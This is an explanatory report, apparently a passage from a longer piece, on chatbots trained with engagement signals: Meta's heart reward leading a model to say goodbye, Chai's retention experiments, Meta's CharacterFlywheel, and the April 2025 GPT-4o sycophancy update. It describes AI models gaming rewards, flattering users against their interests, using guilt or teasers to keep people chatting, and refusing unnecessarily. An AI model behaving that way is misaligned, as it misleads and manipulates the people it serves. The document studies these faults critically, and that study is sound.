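The version with the larger heart weight also began to end conversations for no reason. When one user typed gibberish several times, it answered each message with a farewell and an offer of future help. In another example from Han and colleagues, a user greets the assistant and a high-scoring reply says it was nice chatting and wishes them a wonderful day.

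People often give a heart at the end of a conversation that went well. The heart may be for the whole conversation, but it is attached to the last message, which often contains a farewell. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to have a heart. The reward model couldn't detect that the user had already got what they wanted and was about to leave, so it attributed the heart to the farewell, and a chatbot can write "bye" more easily than it can make a user satisfied and ready to go.

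The team may have made this easier by giving each reward its own set of prompts. As a result, an answer to one of the heart prompts apparently didn't lose any helpfulness points for a misplaced farewell. Han and colleagues suggest that a future version should count hearts only for answers that also score well on helpfulness.

They regard only the version with the larger weight as visibly hacking its reward, but the smaller weight produced a milder form of the same behaviour. That version said "bye" almost three times as often as the baseline, and both versions asked roughly half as many follow-up questions.

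Most of the gain in hearts must have come from something other than the farewells, probably the warmer tone. If every message with "bye" kept its doubled chance of a heart, raising the share of such messages from 0.72% to 2.8% would increase hearts by about 2%, or roughly 20 of the 280 extra hearts. Misplaced farewells would probably earn fewer. The farewells were easy to notice because they were absurd, but it is much harder to tell whether extra warmth is an improvement or another way to collect hearts. Han and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that because users define the reward, researchers can't say in advance what behaviour it will encourage.

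### Training for longer conversations

A chatbot's goodbye may get a heart reaction, but it also ends the conversation, so a company that trained for engagement would have a reason to encourage the chatbot to keep the user talking. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested how popular companion apps respond when someone tries to leave. GPT-4o played the user, chatted briefly and then said goodbye. In 37% of cases, the app tried to make the user feel guilty, hinted at something interesting to come, or used another form of emotional pressure.

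In experiments with 3,300 adults in the United States, such replies increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times. People stayed out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment, and the tactics also made them more inclined to stop using the app. An engagement metric would count a user's angry reply as a success. The study doesn't show whether the companies wrote these tactics into their apps or the chatbots learned them in training.

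Chai, one of the companies whose app the study covered, had described its own engagement training two years earlier in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023). Like Meta's later product, Chai's app lets people chat with characters. Chai trained reward models on what its users did. One predicted whether the user would continue the conversation, another whether the user would accept the answer without pressing a button for a new one, and a third whether both would happen. The chatbot wrote four answers each time, and the app showed the one the reward model scored highest.

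Chai tested the three models on separate groups of new users for 30 days. The table shows the changes compared with a chatbot that had no reward model:

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Retention after 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| User continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| User doesn't ask for a new answer | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The model that lengthened conversations most did the least for retention. This is unlikely to be due to chance, since the margins of error on retention are about 4.5 points. It fits Kleinberg and colleagues' model of the impulsive and reflective selves, in which coming back reveals more about what a person values than staying does. Asking for a new answer is also a fairly clear complaint, whereas people may continue a conversation because the last answer was incomplete.

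Chai also collected explicit ratings by asking users to give stars to 5% of answers. About 84% of the ratings were the maximum of four stars, which left little to learn from. Reward models trained on stars lengthened conversations by at most 10%. An artificial delay of one second shortened conversations by 3%, so their length did not depend only on the answers.

*Blending Is All You Need* (2024), a follow-up from Chai, warns that retention may not match what a company wants to know, and measures engagement by the average time each visiting user spends. Chai's earlier experiment suggests more caution about this measure, because the changes that kept people talking were not the ones that brought the most people back.

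### How Meta measured engagement

Meta's work on characters began in January 2024. Nie and colleagues developed 15 versions of the chatbot, called CharacterFlywheel, and released the last eight to the public between August 2024 and April 2025. They judged each release by the breadth and depth of engagement over seven days. They define both in general terms, but an appendix suggests that breadth counts days of use and depth counts messages sent. For a group of n users, that gives

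breadth = (total days of use across the group) / 7n

depth = (total messages sent) / (number of users who sent any).

They report the change in each as a lift:

lift = 100 × (new version's result / old version's result − 1).

Suppose four people have the old version. Ann uses it on seven days and sends 70 messages, Ben uses it on three days and sends 20, Cara uses it once and sends 6, and Dev never opens it. Breadth is 11/28, or 39%, and depth is 96/3 = 32 messages. Suppose the new version puts Cara off before she sends anything and changes nothing for the others. Breadth falls to 10/28, a lift of −9%, but depth rises to 90/2 = 45, a lift of +41%. Depth rose only because a light user left, so it is informative only when read together with breadth.

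The table shows the lifts for the eight public versions, in percent, with approximate 95% margins. The last two columns show how often Meta's reward model rated the new version's answers above the old version's, first on prompts from the public and then on prompts from internal testing by staff and contractors.

| Version | Breadth | Depth | Win rate, public | Win rate, internal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
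| 8 | −0.4 ± 1.3 | 3.5 ± 4.4 | 52.2% | 49.7% |
| 9 | 1.7 ± 1.0 | 1.4 ± 4.5 | 53.6% | 59.4% |
| 10 | 2.1 ± 1.2 | 3.8 ± 3.5 | 63.7% | 65.8% |
| 11 | 4.5 ± 1.0 | 18.2 ± 2.5 | 66.5% | 63.7% |
| 12 | 0.05 ± 0.4 | −2.9 ± 2.7 | 70.7% | 43.7% |
| 13 | 2.1 ± 0.6 | 19.4 ± 2.3 | 58.8% | 57.3% |
| 14 | 8.8 ± 2.4 | 11.2 ± 3.9 | 68.1% | 57.3% |
| 15 | 0.4 ± 0.5 | 5.0 ± 1.0 | 55.7% | 50.3% |

Nie and colleagues say that seven of the eight versions improved both measures, but their figures show that only six did, because breadth fell slightly in version 8. In four versions (10, 11, 13 and 14), the gains on both measures are unlikely to be due to chance. The largest gains, 8.8% for breadth and 19.4% for depth, come from different versions.

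Pictures contributed to the gains, along with better conversation. Version 9 introduced pictures on request, which raised breadth by 1.7% in a separate comparison, about as much as that version's entire gain. The gain in version 10 came mainly from pictures that the chatbot sent without being asked.

Shorter replies can also raise the message count. Version 13's replies were about 15% shorter than version 12's, so a user who wanted the same amount of text would have had to send about 18% more messages, which is close to the whole gain in depth. However, version 11 had a similar gain even though its replies were 12% longer than its predecessor's, so shorter replies can't account for the overall trend.

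### Annotators as the main signal

Most of the reward came from the preferences of annotators, who chatted with a character or read a logged conversation, then ranked two possible replies by how engaging they were. The team filtered these pairs by criteria such as differences in length and emoji count to stop the reward model from learning superficial preferences.

The team also trained models to predict five user actions: continuing the conversation within ten minutes, giving a heart, giving a thumbs-up, giving a thumbs-down and writing feedback. They used only the predictions for continuing and thumbs-up, and only to help choose examples for the chatbot to imitate.

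Annotators often disagreed about what is engaging. In one experiment, three people judged each pair, and a reward model received extra training on the pairs where all three agreed. Its accuracy on a test set of unanimous pairs rose from 66.8% to 70.9%. Its agreement with one randomly chosen annotator stayed at 59.0%, because a single person's opinion was too noisy to show the improvement.

Users still had a large influence, because the prompts came from their conversations. Nie and colleagues trained two copies of the same model, one on prompts from conversations with the latest version and the other on prompts from conversations with earlier versions. The copy trained on the newer prompts had 1.6% more breadth and 10.6% more depth.

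### Why version 12 failed

In version 12's A/B test, breadth did not change and depth fell by 2.9%. Yet before its release, the reward model had scored its answers higher than those of the previous version in 70.7% of comparisons on public prompts, the highest figure of any version.

Nie and colleagues blame overfitting. A reward model is most reliable for answers like those it was trained on. As the chatbot changes to earn higher scores, it begins to write answers unlike those. The reward model scores some of them too high, and training favours the ones it overrates. A company that picks the best of several Arena scores has a similar problem, but this training could repeat the selection thousands of times.

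On the internal prompts, the reward model scored version 12's answers higher only 43.7% of the time, which suggests that the chatbot had adapted to one set of conversations and had not improved in general. The team also mentions heavy use of emojis, but its figures show emojis in 16.7% of version 12's replies, a smaller share than in version 10's.

After this failure, the team decided to keep the win rate below 65% and aim for about 60%. They report that later versions stayed within the limit. Yet version 14 reached 68.1% on public prompts and had the largest gain in breadth, and version 11 had done well at 66.5% before the rule existed. A second reward model, which reads both answers together, gave version 14 a win rate of 64.0% and version 12 one of 66.8%. The rule holds on that measure, but only narrowly, and it is based on a single failure.

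The gap between the two sets of prompts distinguishes version 12 more clearly, at 27 points compared with no more than 11 for any other version. But only the live test showed that people were using the product less. It could show this because the team had trained the models to score well on predicted preferences and kept actual use as a separate check.

### Four biases in users' ratings

Version 12 was one reason why Meta stopped short of training the characters directly on predicted user reactions. The other was a set of four biases that Nie and colleagues found in those predictions:

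| What users do | What the reward model can learn |
|---|---|
| Skip the rating when the chatbot asks a clarifying question, and rate the final answer | Prefer long answers to questions |
| Give a thumbs-up as they leave, when the chatbot is thanking them or saying good night | Prefer flattery and farewells |
| Rate some uses, such as romantic role-play or making pictures, more favourably than others | Recognise the use instead of judging the answer |
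| Stay pleased or annoyed because of earlier messages | Score the user's mood instead of the latest answer |

The second bias also led Meta AI to say goodbye. Here it appeared with thumbs-up ratings on a different product, which suggests that it comes from how people end conversations rather than from heart reactions in particular.

Invented numbers can illustrate the third. Suppose 95% of ratings are positive in romantic role-play and 70% are positive when people ask for pictures. A reward model can then predict ratings quite well from the type of conversation alone, without evaluating the answers. A chatbot trained on that model's scores could get higher scores by turning an ordinary chat flirtatious. Nie and colleagues don't report that this happened.

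Carried-over mood causes a different problem. A reward model that has mostly learned to detect the user's mood can predict ratings accurately across the logs, but it has little basis for choosing between two answers to the same message, because the earlier conversation is identical for both. The 85% figure for Meta AI's reward model therefore doesn't show that the model could identify the better answer.

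Because of these biases, Meta used the predictions only to select examples. A suitable model wrote several replies to a user's message, the reward models ranked them, and the chatbot trained on the best one if it scored highly enough. This limits the damage from a flawed reward, because the chatbot copies answers that an existing model would already write and doesn't keep searching for ones with higher scores. Training on the best of several answers can still go wrong. The Meta AI team also did this, but repeated the process for around 10,000 steps, and its chatbot learned to say goodbye.

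Correcting the reward model may not be enough either. In one experiment, Nie and colleagues removed all emojis from answers before the reward model scored them, so that extra emojis could not raise the score. The average number per answer still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps, because the chatbot was copying the style of earlier messages in the conversation, which came from previous versions of the product. When a chatbot's answers become part of later prompts, a stylistic pattern can therefore grow even if nothing rewards it. The team now cleans the prompts as well.

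### The case for learning from users

Han and colleagues argue that annotators' preferences are themselves a proxy, because the researchers who write the guidelines may not share users' priorities. The team claims only that hearts are a practical stand-in for true satisfaction.

Nie and colleagues add that social chatbots have no equivalent of a mathematics test, because a friendly conversation has no correct answer. They therefore consider live experiments the best evidence of progress. They also say that most companies in this market reveal little about their methods, and they hope that publishing their own will make the work more rigorous.

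Live use did expose faults that matter to users. Characters often answered in English when people wrote in Hindi. After the team collected examples from real conversations and corrected a bias towards English in the reward model, the failure rate on a difficult test fell from 75% to 1.5%. Unnecessary refusals in public conversations fell from 48.8% in version 9 to 20.4% in version 15. Users are well placed to notice such problems, which a company relying on its own staff could easily miss.

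The argument is weaker when users can't judge how an answer affects them. They may not notice that it is false, and heart reactions did little to separate true answers from false ones. The two teams also draw different lessons from similar data. One wants to rely less on annotators because they don't represent users, while the other relies mainly on annotators because it found users' reactions too noisy and too easy to exploit.

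### What a week of engagement leaves out

Nie and colleagues say the characters serve entertainment, social connection and well-being, but their experiments measured only use over seven days. Han and colleagues report no effect on retention, although they chose hearts partly because hearts were linked to retention. Neither team measured whether people felt better or worse, became dependent on the chatbot, or spent less time with others.

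A longer experiment suggests that first-week results can be misleading. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) adjusted the internal activity of Llama 3.1 70B, the same model as Meta's characters, to make it warmer and more eager to form a relationship, or colder and more formal. They randomly assigned 2,028 UK adults to different settings and asked them to chat with the model for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks.

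In the first session, people rated the warmer versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, as people gradually tired of the warm versions and grew to like the cold ones. At the average rate of change, the gap would have been about 9.6 points after five sessions, so a test lasting one working week would have found more than twice the advantage that remained at the end of the month. People never rated the warmer versions as more helpful, and they found moderate warmth more appealing than the strongest setting.

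Attachment, by contrast, grew. Users of the warmer versions felt about 6 points sadder than other users when conversations ended, and the difference widened over the month. Much of the overall rise in sadness came in the final week, when people were about to lose access. Participants also felt less understood by the chatbot over time, and the month of conversations had no detectable benefit for their mental or social health. If a similar pattern holds for Meta's characters, people could keep coming back while enjoying them less, and neither breadth nor depth would reveal it. But the participants had agreed to chat every weekday, so the experiment can't show how often they would have chatted by choice.

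*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) followed users of Character.AI, a similar product, for about a year, with 1,182 people surveyed at the start and 439 at the end. People who had used the chatbots more intensively at the start were more likely to be still using them, which a company would record as good retention. Those who kept up heavy use reported slightly lower well-being, and spending less time with other people in person explained most of the difference.

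The link was very small, around 0.02 to 0.03 standard deviations. More than 60% of the original participants did not complete the second survey. It also measured chatbot use, time with others and well-being at the same time, so the link may arise because people whose social lives had shrunk turned to chatbots. Zhang and colleagues can't separate these explanations by observation alone. Meta could do so more easily by keeping a random group of users on an older version for a year, as Facebook did for two years with its feed, and asking them and other users how they are.

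## ChatGPT in April 2025: an update trained partly on user ratings

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model, and the chatbot became sycophantic, meaning that it flattered and agreed with people at the expense of accuracy or their interests. Only people in the experiment saw Meta AI say goodbye too often, but OpenAI released a similar fault to everyone, and about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. OpenAI withdrew the update within days and explained what had happened in two posts, first the brief *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* and then the longer account introduced in the first section.

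### From release to rollback

| Date in 2025 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | Began releasing the update |
| Friday 25 April | Completed the release |
| Sunday 27 April | Decided that the model was misbehaving, and changed its system prompt late that night |
| Monday 28 April | Began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours |
| Friday 2 May | Published the longer account |

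A system prompt is a set of instructions given to the model before each conversation. Engineers can change it in minutes, but it affects behaviour less than training does, so the new prompt only reduced the problem until OpenAI restored the older model.

OpenAI says the update not only flattered people but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times article based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, describes a user who mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea. ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". In a more serious example from Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, a user reported that when they claimed to have stopped taking medication and to be hearing radio signals through the walls,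 ChatGPT answered that it was proud of them for speaking their truth. At least some of these users were testing the chatbot, so the examples show what it could say but not how often it did so.

### How a new reward could tip the balance

In the April update, OpenAI added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to its other rewards, which cover qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. It also wanted the model to make better use of newer data and of memory, which lets ChatGPT draw on a user's past conversations. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the influence of the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

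A new reward can do this even if nobody alters the old one. Suppose a user asks about a poor business plan. The main reward gives a candid answer 0.8 and a flattering answer 0.6. A model of users' ratings gives them 0.3 and 0.7, and engineers add this second score with a weight of 0.4. Suppose also that memory allows the flattering answer to mention the user's past successes, which raises its rating score from 0.7 to 0.9. The total rewards are then:

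| Changes made | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Memory only | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Ratings only | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| Both | 0.92 | 0.96 |

An engineer who tested the two changes separately would find that the candid answer scored higher both times. The numbers are invented, but OpenAI does often test small training changes separately before combining them. OpenAI also says that ChatGPT's memory has made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it has no evidence that memory increases sycophancy broadly.

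OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and has published no ablation, an experiment that removes one change at a time to find out which ones mattered. Meta's evidence about heart reactions is stronger in this respect, because Han and colleagues compared versions with different weights on the heart reward. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI staff reached a firmer conclusion, that they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked, but this is still the company's own judgement.

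It is also unclear whether this use of ratings was new. OpenAI described thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a normal part of training in its first post, but said in its second that the update introduced an additional reward based on them. Willison was surprised that OpenAI appeared to be using the ratings this way for the first time, since it had collected them for a couple of years.

ChatGPT also shows users two answers and asks which they prefer. In a Wall Street Journal article, *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*, Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025) attribute GPT-4o's popularity largely to training on user feedback. According to a passage of the article quoted by the blogger ziyunli, ChatGPT collected millions of these choices between answers a day, and staff called training on them "local user preference optimization". Engineers kept relying on such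 signals in later updates, although some staff had warned that overusing them could make the model unsafe.

This history may help explain why the rollback did not remove the problem. To Vima's *Inside OpenAI’s Decision to Kill the AI Model That People Loved* says that the restored version, from March, was sycophantic too. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had complained about "the last couple of" updates. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI didn't want to go back further because the March version was better at maths, science and coding. If the thumbs reward first appeared in April, it can't have caused the sycophancy in March. Training on users' choices between answers might have, but confirming this would take an ablation.

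### How the update passed review

Engineers had made many versions of the April update. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI chose the handful that scored best on intelligence and safety tests and gave them to some users in A/B tests. Staff called the winning version HH. Four employees said that users preferred its answers and were more likely to return to it daily. By then, the share of users who came back each day or week had become an important measure of success at OpenAI.

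OpenAI's offline tests, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts, also looked good, but none of the tests it required before a release measured sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered harm that a malicious user might cause, whereas a sycophantic answer can harm an ordinary person who wants advice. OpenAI tested for some other faults, such as false claims, but mainly to follow overall progress. A sycophancy test used in the same way might have recorded the problem without stopping the release.

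The omission is hard to excuse as a lack of foresight, because OpenAI's published rules for its models already discouraged sycophancy and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance. Its competitor Anthropic had developed a sycophancy test in 2022.

People who tried the model by hand came closest to catching the fault. OpenAI says that some expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style and did not explicitly flag sycophancy. But employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to validate users and keep them talking, and opened a Slack channel to discuss its sycophancy. The difference matters because managers can more easily dismiss vague unease than a named fault that the company's own rules discourage.

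OpenAI then had to weigh the experts' impressions against good test results and satisfied users. It released the update because of the users' response, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

### Why the A/B test favoured the fault

Users' ratings served first as a reward in training and then as evidence for the release. Suppose a rating reflects both the quality of an answer and the user's pleasure at being flattered. If an update lowers quality by 3 points and adds 5 points of pleasure, ratings rise by 2. An A/B test would measure that rise correctly but would not reveal that quality had fallen.

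OpenAI also used the A/B test to choose HH from several candidates, which carries the same risk as private testing on Chatbot Arena. Users' approval therefore helped train the candidates, choose among them and justify releasing HH.

Leaving thumbs ratings out of the test would probably not have been enough, because HH reportedly also did well on side-by-side choices and usage. People tend to prefer chatbots that validate them, according to experiments described in The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize*, and this bias can affect several measures. Nie and colleagues at Meta saw a related effect when thumbs-ups from departing users led a reward model to favour flattery and farewells. OpenAI needed a measure that didn't depend on whether the user enjoyed the answer.

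Complaints exposed the fault within two days of the update's release. The A/B test may have missed it because people in the test were judging answers about their own ideas, while people on social media were reading ChatGPT's praise for somebody else's. Users could also say in a written complaint that the problem was flattery, which they can't do with a thumbs-down. However, Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe the critics as OpenAI's "most vocal users", so most people may still have liked the update.

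### What OpenAI promised and what followed

The two posts promised many changes. Outsiders can check some of them against what OpenAI did later:

| Promise | Later evidence |
|---|---|
| Test for sycophancy before a release | OpenAI published results for GPT-5 in August 2025 |
| Train models to be less sycophantic | It used a sycophancy score as a reward for GPT-5 |
| Let faults in behaviour block a release | Published scores don't show what result would stop one |
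| Give expert testers' impressions more weight | Internal decisions, which outsiders can't observe |
| Let volunteers test updates early | OpenAI planned this only "in some cases" |
| Give more weight to long-term satisfaction | OpenAI says it has changed how it uses feedback |
| Let users choose a personality | Choices in 2025 included "candid", "quirky" and "friendly" |
| Explain even small updates | Safety results for an October 2025 update appeared 24 days after its release |

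The clearest progress is in testing. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a report on the model's training and safety, gives sycophancy scores for a fixed set of messages. The latest GPT-4o scored 0.145, GPT-5's main model 0.052 and its slower reasoning model 0.040, where lower is better. In early A/B tests, GPT-5 gave sycophantic answers 69% less often than GPT-4o to free users and 75% less often to paying users. OpenAI measured this on a random sample of answers, which avoids the selection bias in voluntary ratings.

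These results may have a weakness similar to the April test's. OpenAI used one sycophancy score to train GPT-5 and then reported sycophancy scores as evidence of success. In the system card's section on sycophancy, OpenAI doesn't say whether it used the same scoring method for both. If it did, a model that had learned to flatter people in ways the scoring missed would appear to have improved. *GPT-5s Are Alive* (2025) raises a similar concern.

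*GPT-5s Are Alive* argues that penalising obvious flattery could teach a model to flatter without people noticing. The piece also calls the immediate reduction in flattery a large improvement.

OpenAI has since added tests for emotional reliance. According to the *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025), more than 170 mental health experts helped with the October update, which led to 65–80% fewer responses that fell short of the desired behaviour in sensitive conversations.

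Some outside evidence is consistent with this. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT's yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* describes two findings from an October 2026 Wall Street Journal report. Researchers from City University of New York and King's College London found GPT-5.2 substantially safer than GPT-4o, and the non-profit lab Transluce found that GPT-5.6 Sol was less likely to reinforce possible delusions or encourage unhealthy dependence.

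Milder agreement may be harder to remove. For TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’*, a journalist suggested to ChatGPT that social media had made people happier, and its answer began, "I agree with part of that". When the journalist suggested the opposite in a new conversation, the answer began, "Broadly, yes". Both answers added qualifications, and one pair of questions is only an anecdote, but few users would notice a shift that small in their own conversations.

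### Return visits as a measure of satisfaction

The promise to value long-term satisfaction is harder to assess. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI says it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people leave having done what they came for. It adds that less time in the product is often a sign of success, and it introduced reminders to take breaks during long sessions. But it also tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because this shows that ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to".

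Return visits are probably a better guide than session length, as Kleinberg and colleagues' model of the two selves suggests. But HH reportedly brought more people back each day, so this measure would have supported the April release. Returns over several months might have given a different answer if people had tired of the flattery, but an A/B test lasting a few weeks can't measure them.

Frequent use can also accompany harm. In autumn 2024, OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and ran a month-long study of 981 people. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This may be because people who were already struggling used it more. Whatever the cause, if return visits were used to measure satisfaction, these people would be counted among the most satisfied users.

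Usage also influenced how long OpenAI kept GPT-4o available. OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 in August 2025, but many users protested that they missed it. TechRadar's *'We hear you'* quotes Altman's reply that OpenAI would restore it for subscribers and "watch usage to determine how long to support it". OpenAI later announced that it would retire the model on 13 February 2026, when 0.1% of ChatGPT users still chose it each day. Fortune (2026) estimates that this was about 100,000 people. Only paying subscribers could choose the model, so the share among them was probably higher.

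### User signals and commercial pressure

OpenAI kept training on feedback from users after the rollback. GPT-5 includes a router that sends each question to either the faster model or the slower reasoning model. OpenAI trains the router on signals that include when users switch models, which responses they prefer and whether answers are correct. Switching is fairly strong evidence that the router chose badly, and measuring correctness adds information that users' preferences can't provide.

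OpenAI still considers ratings useful, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, and says it is responsible for interpreting them correctly. This position is reasonable, since user complaints revealed the April fault and a company that ignored users would miss many others. But it leaves open how much influence ratings should have on training.

Later reports suggest OpenAI was under pressure to increase that influence. In October 2025, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the new, safer version wasn't connecting with users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries say his message linked to a memo with a goal of increasing daily active users 5% by the end of the year.

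In December, as competition from Google grew, Altman declared a "code red" and told staff to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals". Schechner and colleagues understand these signals to include one-click ratings from users, as opposed to assessments by professionals. They report that this approach had greatly increased daily use of GPT-4o, and that Altman believed OpenAI had mitigated its worst effects.

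Feedback from more users doesn't necessarily lead to better answers. According to the passage ziyunli quotes, early versions of GPT-4o that relied heavily on user signals showed little improvement on OpenAI's tests of science and reasoning. Singh and colleagues' training experiment with Arena data had a similar result.

In his public response to the code red, quoted in Axios' *The 3 things keeping OpenAI's Sam Altman up at night* (2025), Turley said OpenAI wanted to make ChatGPT more capable, keep growing and make it feel "even more intuitive and personal". The company describes its aim as "healthy engagement" and argues that its interests match its users' because they will keep subscribing if ChatGPT helps them.

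Critics doubt that the two sets of interests match so well. Semafor's *ChatGPT’s latest model ‘noticeably more sycophantic’* (2025) reported that in May 2025 the writer Zvi Mowshowitz accused OpenAI of "optimizing for engagement". Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that training chatbots to keep people coming back was risky, and that some of the harm to users "was foreseen".

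The commercial pressure has continued. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026) says ChatGPT missed a target of one billion weekly users by the end of 2025. OpenAI has also turned to advertising, which it defends in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* as useful to people close to a decision. OpenAI's argument about shared interests works better for subscriptions than for advertising, because advertising revenue can grow with use even when the extra use doesn't help anyone.

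Court cases may eventually reveal more internal evidence. Digital Trends reports at least 13 lawsuits over alleged harm from GPT-4o, and *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes separate suits that eight state attorneys general announced in October 2026. The claims in these suits are allegations. The April update was also public for only a few days, so it can't account for harm that developed over months of use.

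Like flattery, teasers can bring people back to a chatbot. A teaser can prompt another message even when the user already has a complete answer, and a test for sycophancy would not necessarily detect it. TechRadar's *Its most distinguishing characteristic is its humanity* reports that OpenAI has taken steps to reduce teaser-style phrasing in ChatGPT's replies. De Freitas and colleagues found that companion apps used similar hints to keep users who were leaving.

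## Experiments on what user approval rewards

OpenAI changed several things at once in its April 2025 update, so its account can't show how much of ChatGPT's flattery came from training on user ratings. Controlled experiments can separate the causes. In some experiments, people rate chatbots that differ mainly in how much they agree with the user, and in others, researchers train a model on approval and then look at what it has learned.

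### How often chatbots take the user's side

Researchers used to measure sycophancy mostly as agreement with false statements. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured it more broadly, as how often a chatbot approves of the user's actions. For example, if a user writes "I think I did something wrong" and the chatbot replies that they did what was right for them, it contradicts the user but still approves of what they did.

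They tested 11 models on three sets of messages: 3,027 requests for personal advice, 6,560 statements about harmful actions such as forging a signature, and 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole. This is a forum on Reddit where people describe a conflict and readers vote on whether they were in the wrong. In all 2,000 posts, the readers had blamed the writer. A language model then sorted the chatbots' replies, and the researchers calculated

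endorsement rate = approving replies / (approving replies + disapproving replies).

The chatbots approved of the writer's behaviour in 51% of the forum posts and 47% of the statements about harmful actions. On the advice requests, people's endorsement rate was 39%. Cheng and colleagues report that the chatbots' rate was 48% higher, apparently meaning percentage points, which would put it at about 87%.

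The formula leaves out replies that took no clear position. The typical model took a clear position on only 1,432 of the 6,560 harmful actions, or 22%. If it approved of 47% of those, it openly approved of about a tenth of the whole set. That is still too many, but a reader could easily take the 47% to mean almost half of all the harmful actions.

### Agreement earns higher ratings

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four conflicts from the forum and read a reply that approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it over eight turns with a chatbot that took their side or didn't.

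The table shows how much the agreeing replies changed people's answers, in points on a seven-point scale, compared with the disagreeing ones. All the differences are statistically significant.

| Answer | Imagined conflict, first experiment | Imagined conflict, second experiment | Real conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| I was in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| I would try to repair the conflict | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
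| The response was of high quality | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| I trust the adviser's ability | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| I trust the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| I would come back with similar questions | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who had received disagreement apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received agreement.

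In the imagined conflicts, people therefore gave higher ratings to advice that the forum's readers would have thought wrong. The live chat is more realistic, but nobody outside the conflict knew who was to blame. Some of the people who became less willing to apologise may have had nothing to apologise for, so the chat is better evidence of what people like than of harm.

Participants could not easily tell that the chatbot was flattering them. They rated the agreeing and disagreeing chatbots equally objective, according to the researchers' university (Stanford University, 2026), so a company would probably not detect the problem by adding a survey question about fairness. Telling people that a reply came from an AI made them trust it less, but it didn't make them less likely to be swayed by its agreement.

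The experiments compared an agreeing chatbot with a disapproving one and had no neutral condition, because people tended to read neutral replies as approval. So the gap could come from the agreeing chatbot making people more confident, the disapproving one making them less confident, or both. A University of Michigan study of 482 adults, described in Gadget's *What happens when AI disagrees with you?*, suggests that agreement has the larger effect. People chose what to do in a hypothetical dilemma and then read an AI response. Agreement made them more confident in their choice. Disagreement did not significantly reduce their confidence, but it made them less interested in using AI for such conversations again.

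Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, did include a neutral chatbot, which offered several perspectives without taking a side. In their experiment with 1,099 people, one conversation with an agreeing chatbot didn't make participants blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than one with the neutral chatbot did. Cheng and colleagues measured slightly different outcomes, so both results can be right. But the harm from one agreeable conversation may look smaller when it is compared with a balanced answer instead of a critical one.

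Users still approve more of an agreeing chatbot when it is compared with a neutral one. Ibrahim and colleagues asked 391 people to discuss a personal problem with one of these two chatbots. The agreeing chatbot scored 0.54 standard deviations higher for emotional support and 0.73 higher for making people feel valued. The two scored about the same for practical advice and new perspectives.

### Liking a chatbot and learning from it

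In an experiment published in *Computers in Human Behavior* in 2026, Hall and Hart compared how much people liked a chatbot with how much they felt they had learned from it. According to Lee's Korean blog article *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* (2026), 438 people each discussed a relationship problem with one of three chatbots. One affirmed their thinking, one challenged it, and one was a popular model with no special instructions.

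People liked the affirming chatbot more, enjoyed the conversation more and were more eager to use it again. People who talked to the challenging chatbot felt they had learned more, and they wrote longer, more developed messages. The ordinary chatbot had much the same effects as the affirming one.

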